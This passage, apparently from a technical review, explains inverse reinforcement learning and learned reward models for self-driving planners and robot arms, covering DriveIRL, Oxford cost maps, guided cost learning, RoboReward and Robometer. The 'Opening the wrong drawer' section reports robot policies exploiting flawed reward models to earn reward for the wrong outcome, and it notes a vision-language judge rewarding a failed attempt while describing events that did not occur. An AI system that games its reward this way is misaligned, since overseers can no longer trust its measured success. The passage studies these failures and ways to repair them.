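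The scores also overlap with the features. The safety score includes a minimum time to collision, and the comfort score includes limits on jerk and sideways acceleration. Engineers chose the scores and the features with the same idea of good driving in mind, so the test can't reveal a consideration missing from both. For example, none of the scores in the table would show that the car habitually stopped across hotel driveways.

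The network's design matters about as much as most of the features. When the researchers kept all six feature groups but stopped them from influencing one another, the collision rate rose to 1.8%. With a single plain network that took all the features at once, safety fell to 0.816, lower than in any row of the table. The network's flexibility helped only in an arrangement that the researchers found by trying several.

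### DriveIRL against a hand-written rule

The Intelligent Driver Model can also drive the car itself, without any demonstrations. On 3,000 other clips, Phan-Minh and colleagues compared it with DriveIRL and with a planner that stays in its lane at a constant speed.

| Planner | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Distance from human | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.930 | 0.815 | 0.971 | 2.20 | 0.1% |
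| DriveIRL without safety filter | 0.916 | 0.830 | 0.986 | 2.35 | 0.3% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.891 | 0.898 | 0.987 | 4.48 | 0.5% |
| Constant speed | 0.669 | 0.992 | 0.902 | 3.96 | 16.1% |

The hand-written formula achieves about 90% of the safety gain that the unfiltered DriveIRL makes over constant speed. It also makes the same progress as DriveIRL and gives a more comfortable ride. The demonstrations made the biggest difference to how closely the car resembles a human driver. DriveIRL's distance from the human's path is about half that of the formula, and the formula is even less human-like than driving at a constant speed.

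The simulator scores are probably somewhat too low for all these planners. Other vehicles do not react when the car drives more slowly than the recorded human did, which can cause collisions that would not happen on the road. The simulator also moves the car directly from point to point along its trajectory, which can exaggerate jerk. But the Intelligent Driver Model was tested in the same simulator and still scored higher on comfort.

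On the Strip, a trained operator sat in the car and took over when necessary. Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The operator took over where the test rules required it, and twice because the car did something undesirable. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, again about 80% of the distance, and the operator took over only where the rules required it. Two unwanted manoeuvres are too few to measure the filter's effect, but the tests do show that the learned score worked in real traffic, with vehicles cutting in and drivers braking abruptly.

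### How much the generator left to learn

Phan-Minh and colleagues also tested the generator's proposals directly. For each six-second clip, they found the proposal closest to the path the human drove and scored it as if a perfect imitator had chosen it. These proposals were on average 0.31 metres from the human's path, with a safety score of 0.984 and no collisions. The network's own choices averaged 1.22 metres away, with a safety score of 0.968 and no collisions.

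A perfect imitator would thus gain only 0.016 in safety over the trained network. Comfort depends even more on the generator. The human drivers scored 0.962, the proposals closest to their paths 0.880, and the network's choices 0.851, so about three quarters of the shortfall in comfort came from the generator's proposals. Phan-Minh and colleagues conclude that their model scores close to the best possible for this set of proposals, though it could still get closer to the human's path.

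The choice among proposals still matters a great deal, as the constant-speed planner's crashes show. But the proposals differ mainly in acceleration, so the network mostly has to learn when to slow down and by how much. It never compares overtaking a slow bus with waiting behind it, so it cannot learn from the demonstrations which option drivers prefer. The published comparisons do not include a hand-tuned score for the same proposals and feature groups, so they do not isolate what the demonstrations added.

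### Training a network in place of a weighted sum

DriveIRL's network starts from finished features. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed that a network could construct the features as well. Their method keeps the maximum entropy model but lets a neural network with parameters θ compute the reward r(s) of each state. The gradient is then

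∇L(θ) = Σ (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) · ∂r(s)/∂θ

where the sum runs over all states, μ_D(s) is how often the demonstrators visited state s, and E[μ(s)] is how often the current model predicts that they would. On a map divided into cells, one round of training works like this:

1. The network computes a reward for every cell.
2. A planning algorithm calculates how people would move if these were the true rewards, with better routes being more likely.
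3. The method subtracts the predicted number of visits to each cell from the actual number.
4. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, traces each cell's error back to the parameters that produced its reward, and adjusts them.

If drivers cross a cell on 80% of trips and the model predicts 50%, the error is +0.3 and training raises the cell's reward. The same parameters compute the reward of every other cell, so the reward also rises wherever the input is similar. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∂r(s)/∂w is the feature vector f(s), and the formula reduces to the difference in feature counts that Ziebart and colleagues used.

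Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on artificial grid worlds. In one of them, every cell is randomly red or blue. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the block around it are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A weighted sum of the nine colours can't represent this pattern, but the network learned it. They then withheld the list of neighbouring colours and gave the network only the contents of each cell, so it also had to learn that the neighbours mattered. This required more demonstrations, but with enough of them the results approached those with the ready-made features.

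The experiment shows that IRL can construct a spatial feature that nobody supplied, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers defined the reward entirely in terms of the colours, so the input contained everything relevant to the reward and almost nothing else. A program generated the demonstrations from that reward, with 30% of the moves chosen at random.

### Cost maps from laser scans

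A year later, the Oxford group applied the method to a real vehicle. In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) recorded 13 people driving a modified golf cart on footpaths and cycle lanes in the English town of Milton Keynes. Together, the drivers covered more than 120 kilometres over a year. The researchers cut the recordings into over 25,000 demonstrations, each about 15 metres long. The network had to use data from two laser scanners on the cart to produce a cost map, which assigns a cost, or negative reward, to every patch of ground nearby.

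The researchers reduced the sensor measurements considerably before giving them to the network, although the paper's abstract describes these maps as built directly from raw measurements. They divided a 25-by-25-metre square into cells 25 centimetres wide. For each cell, the network received three numbers: the average height of the laser points, the variance of their heights, and whether any scan had reached the cell. These numbers include no information about colour or what an object is, so a bollard and a child of the same height might produce much the same numbers.

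The hand-made cost map that the group was using on its vehicles also relies mainly on height variance. It treats a cell with a large variance as an obstacle and a cell that no scan reached as impassable, then widens every obstacle by the radius of the cart. Engineers had therefore already selected a statistic that indicates obstacles, so the network did not have to find one among many possible measurements. It still had to learn how to use height variance, including how a cell's surroundings affect its cost.

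Nobody knows the true cost of each patch of ground, so Wulfmeier and colleagues checked the maps in two ways. They measured how far each map's predicted paths were from the drivers' actual paths. They also drew artificial paths that hit obstacles, set each map's cost limit low enough to reject all of them, and counted how many real paths that limit also rejected.

| Cost map | Distance from drivers' paths | Real paths wrongly rejected |
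|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 0.284 | 44.1% |
| Standard network | 0.221 | 47.1% |
| Network with pooling | 0.230 | 100% |
| Multi-scale network | 0.200 | 20.6% |

All three networks predict the drivers' paths better than the hand-made map, but only the multi-scale network is better at recognising drivable ground. Pooling summarises neighbouring cells, which smooths the map but blurs the position of obstacles. At the strict cost limit, the cart would never move if it used the map from the network with pooling. The multi-scale network combines a pooled branch with one that preserves exact positions. All three networks learned from the same inputs and demonstrations, so the difference between an unusable map and the best one came from the researchers' choice of network.

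The learned map was also less affected when the researchers introduced a one-degree error in the angle of one scanner, which makes flat ground look uneven at a distance. With this error, the hand-made map rejected 97.1% of real paths, while the learned map rejected 52.5%. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that people often drove over ground that produced such readings, so the network could learn that it was safe. Like Google's correction for the gate in Nottingham, this adjustment makes up for faulty data and is not evidence of what the drivers wanted.

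The maps also cover only fixed surroundings. A separate module chooses the cart's speed and handles anything that moves, so any slowing near pedestrians in the drivers' demonstrations had no effect on the learned cost.

### Why the researchers restored human knowledge

The gradient formula explains a weakness of these maps. If neither the drivers nor the simulated planner visits a cell, both visit counts are zero and the cell contributes no error. The network then estimates the cell's cost from its resemblance to visited cells. The resemblance may be poor, because laser points become sparser with distance, so the same wall looks different at 5 metres and at 12. Stairs, slopes and underpasses hardly appear in the demonstrations.

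In *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) therefore trained the network in two stages. The network first learned to reproduce the hand-made cost map, which provides a target for every cell, including those where nobody drove. A program can generate these maps, so this stage needed no extra human labelling. They then used IRL to adjust the network to fit the demonstrations.

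With shorter demonstrations and some changes to the input, the distance from the drivers' paths was 0.286 for the hand-made map, 0.218 for IRL alone and 0.182 for the two stages together. The researchers consider the gain in safety more important than the gain in prediction. The hand-made map seldom accepts a path that leads to a collision, but it rejects many good ones. IRL alone accepts more of the good paths but makes more dangerous mistakes. The two-stage method is nearly as reliable as the hand-made map and accepts far more drivable ground.

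The refined network also corrected some errors in the hand-made map, which marked a cell as an obstacle if the heights within it varied by more than a set limit. A slope can exceed that limit and look impassable, and so can an underpass, because the laser hits both floor and ceiling. Stairs can stay below the limit and look safe. In the paper's examples, the refined network marks slopes as drivable and stairs as obstacles. A plausible reason is that the planner's routes initially crossed places that the drivers avoided, and the resulting error raised the cost there. These are selected examples, and the study does not measure how often the network identifies stairs correctly.

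Every learned version of the cost map shows obstacles that do not exist, starting about 13 metres away. The demonstrations stop at that distance because the researchers ended the recordings there, but the simulated planner sometimes goes further. The distant cells therefore have predicted visits but no recorded ones, so training raises their cost even though the drivers were not avoiding them and the ground is good.

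As a next step, Wulfmeier and colleagues suggested training a network to learn only the difference between the hand-made map and the cost that best explains human driving. Google later did something similar with its per-edge parameters for routes. *Large-scale cost function learning for path planning using deep inverse reinforcement learning*, a 2017 journal article on the Oxford project, presents the method as a way both to avoid manual design and to refine hand-made maps.

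### Learned rewards in later driving planners

Later work divided the job between engineers and learning in different ways. In *Driving Style Encoder* (2019), a network supplies a planner with a new reward function as the situation changes, because tuning one by hand for many driving styles is impractical. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021), a network computes costs from a map that gives the probability of each of several named classes in every cell. The network can learn features from how the classes are arranged, but a property that cuts across them, such as whether a surface is slippery, would be hard to express.

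Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, kept the reward simple and put most of the learning into forecasting. Their generator proposes 10 to 30 trajectories, including lane changes, and a large network predicts how the surrounding road users would respond to each. IRL then fits weights for hand-specified features: speed, acceleration and jerk, distance to other vehicles, and the probability of a collision. The researchers found that learning the weights was crucial for matching human judgement, and that forecasts that account for the car's own plan improved its driving. Better forecasts make features like collision probability more accurate without adding to the list of what drivers care about.

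Motional's researchers later published a benchmark that includes the kind of data they had used for DriveIRL. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) lists DriveIRL, the Pittsburgh taxi model and the original deep method from Oxford as examples of maximum entropy IRL with handcrafted features. This is only partly right for the Oxford method, because the network constructed the spatial features in some of its experiments.

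The nuPlan benchmark contains 1,282 hours of driving from four cities. On a combined score from 0 to 1, with other vehicles that react to the car, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model scored 0.76 and the better of two learned planners scored 0.67. The learned planners imitate drivers directly and have no reward function. When the task was only to match the human's recorded path, the learned planner scored 0.90 and the formula 0.30. Karnchanachari and colleagues caution that the simulated vehicles also follow a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, which may favour it as a planner. However, the formula also scored higher when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, by 0.73 to 0.68.

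The winner of the first public nuPlan competition worked much like DriveIRL, but with a hand-written score. It generated a handful of trajectories and chose among them using a rule based on collisions, road edges, traffic law and comfort. A learned model corrected only the later part of the plan. The result shows that engineers could still write a competitive score for this task without fitting it to demonstrations. It doesn't prove that a hand-written score is better than a learned one, because the published results don't include DriveIRL. The results date from March 2024, and the ranking may have changed since.

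Karnchanachari and colleagues also trained the better imitation planner on Las Vegas data alone and tested it in other cities. With reactive traffic, it scored 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. A learned reward might transfer better, because a short time to collision is dangerous in any city. But Phan-Minh and colleagues trained and tested DriveIRL only in Las Vegas, so they did not test whether the weight it gives to a short time to collision would suit traffic in Singapore.

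## Robot manipulation: placing a dish, pouring almonds, and rewards learned from video

Motional's engineers could name six groups of features for following traffic, but Finn and colleagues found it harder to write down what counts as placing a plate well in a dish rack. When they designed a cost function by hand, the robot moved fast but so aggressively that it cracked a plate during training. Their method, guided cost learning, learns the cost from demonstrations, and they describe it as working "without any hand-specified cost features". Nobody programmed the robot to keep a cup upright or to slow down near the rack. But the researchers specified a good deal in other ways, and the success of the learned cost depends heavily on those choices.

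### How guided cost learning works

The method keeps the maximum entropy model, with a cost c in place of a reward:

P(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

Unlike DriveIRL, which chose from a short list of proposals, a robot arm with seven joints can move in infinitely many ways, and its designers have no exact model of how a plate slides against a rack. Finn and colleagues therefore estimate Z from movements that the robot actually tries:

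Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

The sum runs over M sampled movements, and q(τ) is how likely the robot's controller was to produce the movement τ. Dividing by q corrects for the controller trying some movements more often than others. The estimate is poor if the samples miss the low-cost movements, because these contribute most to Z. However, nobody knows which movements have a low cost until the method has learned the cost. Guided cost learning deals with this by improving the cost and the controller together:

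1. The robot runs its current controller a few times, and the method adds the resulting movements to its collection.
2. The method estimates Z from the whole collection.
3. It adjusts the cost function so that the demonstrations become more probable, which lowers their cost relative to the robot's own best attempts.
4. It improves the controller under the new cost, with a limit on how much the controller may change, and returns to the first step.

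If the robot only flails, almost any cost function that gives the demonstrations a lower cost than flailing will fit. As the controller improves, the sampled movements come closer to succeeding, and the cost function must assign a lower cost to good movements than to almost good ones.

The cost itself is a small neural network followed by a fixed formula:

c(x, u) = ‖A y(x) + b‖² + w‖u‖²

Here x stands for the inputs, y(x) for the features the network computes from them, and u for the torques on the robot's motors. Training adjusts A, b and the network. The researchers fixed the torque weight w themselves.

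A network this flexible can fit a few dozen demonstrations in many ways, so Finn and colleagues added two regularisers. The first penalises sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls:

Σ [(c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁))]²

The second is the penalty on costs that do not fall steadily during a demonstration, which assumes that the task has an endpoint. In simulated reaching and peg-insertion tasks, the smoothness penalty improved performance in all four settings, and without it the robot could not get the peg into the hole. The penalty on costs that do not fall steadily helped in three of the four.

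### Placing a dish and pouring almonds

For the physical tasks, people demonstrated by guiding the arm of a PR2 research robot by hand. The paper's main text gives 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, though its appendix lists only 20 for the dish task. In the dish task, the robot had to put a plate in the correct slot without breaking it. In the pouring task, it had to carry a cup of almonds upright to another cup and then tip it. The success rate for pouring is the share of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup.

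| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | Learned cost reused alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not reported |

Relative entropy IRL, an older method, samples from a fixed distribution. Finn and colleagues gave it the same network and regularisers, so the difference between the first two columns comes mainly from the better samples. The affine cost uses the same formula with the raw inputs in place of the network's features.

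The pouring result is strong evidence for learned features. In Google Maps, replacing a weighted sum with a small neural network added less than one percentage point to the share of exact matches. In the pouring task, using a network took the robot from spilling every almond to pouring about 13 of the 15 into the cup. A likely reason is that the right tilt depends on position, since the robot has to keep the cup it holds upright on the way and tip it on arrival. The network could learn this from the demonstrations without anyone having to describe it.

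The last column shows how well the learned cost transferred to a new position. The researchers kept the cost fixed and trained a new controller there. This always worked for the dish, but for the almonds the rate fell to 34%, or about five almonds in 15. When the robot continued to adjust the cost while practising at the new position, the rate reached 84.7% without any new demonstrations there.

Finn and colleagues explain that the learned cost tends to describe good behaviour only near the movements the robot sampled. They suggest that, on hard tasks, one can keep the controller and discard the cost. This is sensible if the goal is to pour almonds into a cup, but it is less useful for learning what people value, because the cost was supposed to represent what the demonstrator wanted.

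### What the researchers specified

The learned cost transferred perfectly in the dish task in large part because its inputs describe the gripper relative to the target slot. When the researchers choose another slot, they tell the robot where it is, and the cost moves with it. The test was also fairly easy, because people had demonstrated nine positions along a 43-centimetre rack and the position used for learning lay among them.

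In the pouring task, Finn and colleagues did not give the cost function the location of the target cup. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on 3,000 camera images from the demonstrations. From its output they kept two points in the image, each with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The cost function received the positions and velocities of these points and of the gripper, but how they related to pouring had to be learned.

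The two points are more fully learned features than Google's per-edge corrections, because they track the cup even in places where nobody has put it before. The autoencoder, rather than IRL, learned them by reconstructing images, without any information about which movements were good. The researchers had chosen a design that describes a scene by the positions of things in it, so the points suit a task in which the cup's location matters but would poorly represent how full the cup is.

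This difference in inputs may explain why the transfer score was lower for pouring, but pouring is also a harder movement, so comparing the two tasks does not isolate the effect of the inputs.

The torque penalty is more direct evidence against the claim. The researchers chose to penalise torque, a measurable property of the robot's behaviour, and set the weight of the penalty, so it is a hand-specified feature, although an ordinary one in robotics. The penalty discourages forceful movements, which may partly explain why the robot placed the plate carefully. Finn and colleagues did not report how the robot behaves without it.

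The researchers also tried to learn a cost directly from image pixels, but report in a footnote that the problem was "too underdetermined to succeed". One difficulty they mention is that images from demonstrations look very different from images of the robot acting alone, especially when a person guides the arm by hand. A network could fit the demonstrations perfectly by giving a low cost to any image with a human hand in it.

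So the claim holds for the shape of the cost function, apart from the torque term. The robot learned how tilt should depend on position from about 30 demonstrations, without engineers writing it down. But the engineers chose a small set of inputs that made this easy to learn, and the method failed when they removed that help.

### Reward models that start from pretrained networks

Most robot reward models published in 2025 and 2026 work from camera images. They start from a vision-language model, a large network already trained on many images and texts, and take the goal from a written instruction such as "open the middle drawer".

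*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), sorts methods by how they produce a reward. Some use a pretrained network without further training, for example by measuring how well an image matches the instruction. Others train on the order of frames in successful demonstrations, on comparisons between attempts, or on progress scores. Still others have a language model write the reward as a program. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward can improve a robot's behaviour without representing progress accurately, and that an accurate estimate of progress can still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

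Some of these methods do not use demonstrations. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a person only describes the task in words. While the robot practises, Google's Gemini model analyses clips of its attempts and rates them on a scale such as "very bad" to "very good". The method then trains a reward function to predict the ratings. This is reward learning but not IRL, because nobody demonstrates the task. What counts as a good attempt depends on the written description and on how Gemini interprets it.

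### RoboReward: failures made from successes

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations, human scores and machine-written labels to train models that score robot videos. Given a video and the robot's instruction, the models output a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of the training videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. The rest come from RoboArena, an evaluation project in which people scored robots' successful and failed attempts at tasks.

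Demonstrations nearly always succeed, so a model trained only on them could learn to give every video a 5. Lee and colleagues created failures from successful videos by cutting some short. For others, they had language models invent a different instruction that the same video would satisfy partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model from OpenAI, checked the resulting scores. This process produced 45,072 training examples.

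The researchers tested the models on 2,831 examples whose task descriptions did not appear in training. The larger of their two models, with 8 billion parameters, was off by 0.665 points on average, compared with 0.892 for the pretrained model it started from. GPT-5 mini came second among the 22 models tested, at 0.691.

These numbers may overstate how well the training method works, because outside RoboArena the failures in the test set came from the same relabelling and clipping as those in the training set. A person checked every test example, but could see GPT-5 mini's reasoning while doing so. When Lee and colleagues left the artificial failures out of training, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On the RoboArena videos, which show real failures, it barely changed (0.806 with the artificial failures and 0.797 without). The researchers conclude that the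 artificial failures prepare the model for a wider range of robots and scenes. The results could also mean that the model learned to recognise the kind of failure this procedure creates.

A test on a real robot does not have this problem. Lee and colleagues trained a robot arm on two tasks that the reward model had not seen, and measured success over 20 trials of each task.

| Source of reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
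|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Rewards from RoboReward produced most of the improvement that rewards from a human judge did, and much more than those from a Google model designed for reasoning about robots. The Google model gave one video full marks for opening a drawer, although the drawer had stayed shut. When prompted to describe the video, it generated a description in which the gripper closed around the handle and pulled.

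The five-point scale is also specified by hand. Lee and colleagues wrote rules to distinguish minor from major faults, and for the invented instructions they told the language models to judge only the final state. Under such a rule, a robot that slams a plate into the rack gets the same score as one that sets it down gently, as long as the plate is undamaged.

### Robometer: elapsed time as a measure of progress

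*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, including over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. The model scores every moment of an attempt. In successful demonstrations, the training label for progress is the fraction of the video that has elapsed, so the fourth of eight frames is labeled 50% complete.

The second regulariser in guided cost learning makes the same assumption, but it only mildly constrains the learned cost, whereas here the assumption defines the correct answer. This lets labels be generated automatically, and the assumption is roughly true for picking up a banana, but it would also count a pause or a detour as progress.

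Elapsed time is also undefined for a failed attempt, so Liang and colleagues trained the model on comparisons as well. They trained it to rank a successful attempt above a failed one, a video that matched the instruction above one that did not, and a normal video above one that partly ran backwards. They could generate all these comparisons automatically.

They tested the model on 976 recordings from three universities. The recordings cover six types of robot, counting human hands as one, and three of the six were missing from the training data. In the table, frame order measures how closely the scores follow elapsed time in successful videos. Ranking measures how well the scores put failed, partly successful and successful attempts in order, where 1 is a perfect order and about 0 is a random one.

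| Version | Frame order | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed-time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and recorded failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Without the pretrained vision-language model | 0.51 | 0.01 |

A model trained only on the timing of demonstrations predicts the timing of new demonstrations almost perfectly, but is much worse at telling good attempts from bad because the demonstrations hardly show what failure looks like. The frame-order score doesn't reveal this problem because it is based on the same assumption as the labels.

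The last row suggests that pretraining supplies much of what the model needs to judge a new scene, though the replacement network was also much smaller, which may explain part of the collapse. Pretraining still looks like a third source of reward features, alongside engineers who name them and IRL that extracts them from demonstrations. These features come from a network that learned to relate images to text before it saw any robot data. Training on robot data then teaches the model which of them indicate progress.

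When Liang and colleagues used Robometer to train a real robot, its success rate on a simple task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. With the smaller RoboReward model as the reward, it reached 55%. On a two-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward often assigned the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

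They also note that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or grip firmness, may miss a failure until it becomes visible, and has not been trained to recognise dangerous states. If it had supplied the reward for placing the dish in the rack, it might have detected the excessive force only when the plate cracked.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Robometer has a version of the fault its developers found in RoboReward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open as a distraction. They compared the learned reward models with the simulator's measure of whether the middle drawer had opened. At the start, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points.

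| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three rewards appear to work if judged only by success rate. The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% for policies trained with the simulator's measure.

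The usual accuracy check doesn't reveal the problem either. If we pick one success and one failure at random from the robot's initial attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieves very little, and these are easy to score low. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, Robometer scores the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. These cases make up only about a sixth of the failures, so they have little effect on the overall figure.

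Luo and colleagues explain the rise in wrong drawers with a formula close to the maximum entropy model. Robot training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the initial policy π₀. The best policy under such a penalty is

π*(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose that the robot starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures. If the reward model scores both kinds of opened drawer equally, and training makes each of them 2.7 times as likely relative to the other failures, successes rise to 30% and wrong drawers to 25%. The reward model never has to prefer the wrong drawer. It only has to prefer it to doing nothing.

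Researchers can check this explanation's predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy, and Luo and colleagues predicted which of three cube arrangements would cause trouble. Training with Robometer raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

Even when robots train on accurate rewards, using a vision-language model to check the results still requires care. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), robots learn from the true outcome. As they improve, the model monitoring them wrongly accepts fewer failures in total but a larger share of the failures that remain.

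Luo and colleagues repaired the drawer reward with a rule. Before Robometer scores an attempt, a program redraws the video with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward, and training raises successes by 14.1 points and openings of the wrong drawer by only 1.9. Like the Oxford group with its cost maps, Luo and colleagues improved a learned reward by adding human knowledge, here that only the objects named in the instruction should count. That rule is right for the drawers, but if the robot knocked over a glass on its way to the cabinet, the program would redraw the glass upright before Robometer scored the video.

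## Why demonstrations alone do not settle which features matter

Luo and colleagues could repair the drawer reward because they knew which objects should count. When nobody knows this, it is difficult to learn from demonstrations which of many possible features matter. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. A short list of features may omit something people care about, but with a long list, or a network that works on raw measurements, many different rewards fit the same behaviour. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup around a laptop. From one demonstration, the robot could infer that the person wants to protect the laptop, wants the cup upright, or likes curved movements.

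### A school missing from the feature list

In the earlier example, route A takes 10 minutes and has 4 left turns, route B takes 12 minutes and has none, and 73% of drivers take B. With a penalty of 0.5 per minute, the fitted penalty for a left turn is also 0.5. But suppose these drivers don't mind left turns. They avoid route A because it passes a school, which has a penalty of 2.

The drivers' true reward for route A is −(10 × 0.5) − 2 = −7. The fitted model, which includes only minutes and turns, gives −(10 × 0.5) − (4 × 0.5) = −7. Both give route B a reward of −(12 × 0.5) = −6, so they make identical predictions. Now consider a town with the same two routes and no school:

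| | Reward of A | Reward of B | Share taking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, school on A | −7 | −6 | 73% |
| Fitted model, school on A | −7 | −6 | 73% |
| Drivers, no school | −5 | −6 | 27% |
| Fitted model, no school | −7 | −6 | 73% |

In the new town, the fitted model predicts that 73% of drivers will take the slower route to avoid turns. Drivers don't mind turns, so the true share is 1/(1 + e), or about 27%.

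More recordings from the first town would not change this. If the analyst recorded equal numbers of drivers in both towns, half of all the drivers would take route B. The fitted penalty for a turn would fall to 0.25, and the model would predict that 50% of drivers in each town take route B. The analyst could then see that the model is wrong by 23 percentage points in each town, but would still have to work out that a school explains the error.

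A neural network that receives only minutes and turns has the same problem, because its inputs are identical for the two towns. Bobu and colleagues make the general point that the choice of features limits which rewards an algorithm can learn, however flexible the function that combines them.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Suppose that the analyst hears about the school and adds it to the list, with a penalty h. In the first town, the only route past the school is also the only one with left turns. With a minute still at 0.5, the recordings require only that

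4t + h = 2

where t is the penalty for a turn. The drivers might mind only the turns (t = 0.5, h = 0), only the school (t = 0, h = 2), or some of each. Adding the missing feature has made the right answer possible without making it any more likely. A network that receives camera images faces the same problem with far more candidates, and Finn and colleagues failed when they tried to learn a cost directly from pixels.

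Identifiability is the question of whether only one reward fits the demonstrations. If we assume only that the demonstrator behaves optimally, a reward that is the same everywhere always fits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) calls such rewards degenerate because they cannot distinguish the demonstrators' behaviour from worse behaviour.

The maximum entropy model rules out a constant reward when drivers clearly favour one route, but it still leaves a great deal open. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits a policy π:

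r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and ν can be any function that gives each state a value at each time, as long as it is zero at the end. An analyst can therefore make up these values and still obtain a reward that reproduces the observed behaviour exactly.

The formula is closely related to potential shaping, which changes a reward by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any function Φ of the state. Without discounting, for example, this could mean adding 5 whenever a driver enters the old town and subtracting 5 whenever one leaves. All routes between the same two places gain or lose the same total, so the predicted routes do not change. But if planners used the reward to predict where people want to go, trips ending in the old town would look 5 units better than they are.

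Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which behaviour is best. The rest can become a problem when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward with the right optimal policies keeps them if only the starting point changes. The standard methods offer no such guarantee if the effects of actions or the discount factor change.

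How much ambiguity remains in practice depends on the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measures, in many small artificial layouts, the share of possible reward weights that remain consistent with the data. This share is small in some layouts and much larger in others. When it is large, the reason is typically that the layout's best trajectories have similar features.

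*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines demonstrators who discount the future at different, unknown rates. In a toy problem with two demonstrators, the researchers found a reward that reproduced the behaviour for every combination of discount factors they tried. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

Observing people in several environments can remove much of this ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner who can choose how the environment responds to actions needs only a few experiments to recover the reward as fully as theory allows. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that demonstrations under two suitably different environments or discount factors determine the reward up to a constant, if the demonstrators follow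 the maximum entropy model. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides a test for whether a set of demonstrators is varied enough to identify the reward, including when the reward is a weighted sum of given features.

To extend the route example, suppose another town has two routes that take 10 and 12 minutes. Neither has left turns, and the faster one passes a school. If 73% of drivers take the slower route, then −1 + h = 1, so h is 2 and t must be 0. One well-chosen comparison is enough to determine both values, provided that the school is on the list of features.

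If the list omits a feature that matters, varied data can strongly support the wrong reward. Suppose that the list again contains only minutes and turns, and that the first town has another pair of routes, taking 10 and 12 minutes, with no turns and no school. If 27% of drivers take the slower route, the penalty per minute must be 0.5, a value the analyst previously had to assume. Together, the two pairs of routes now fit exactly one reward, which includes a penalty of 0.5 for a left turn even though no driver minds turning left.

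### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

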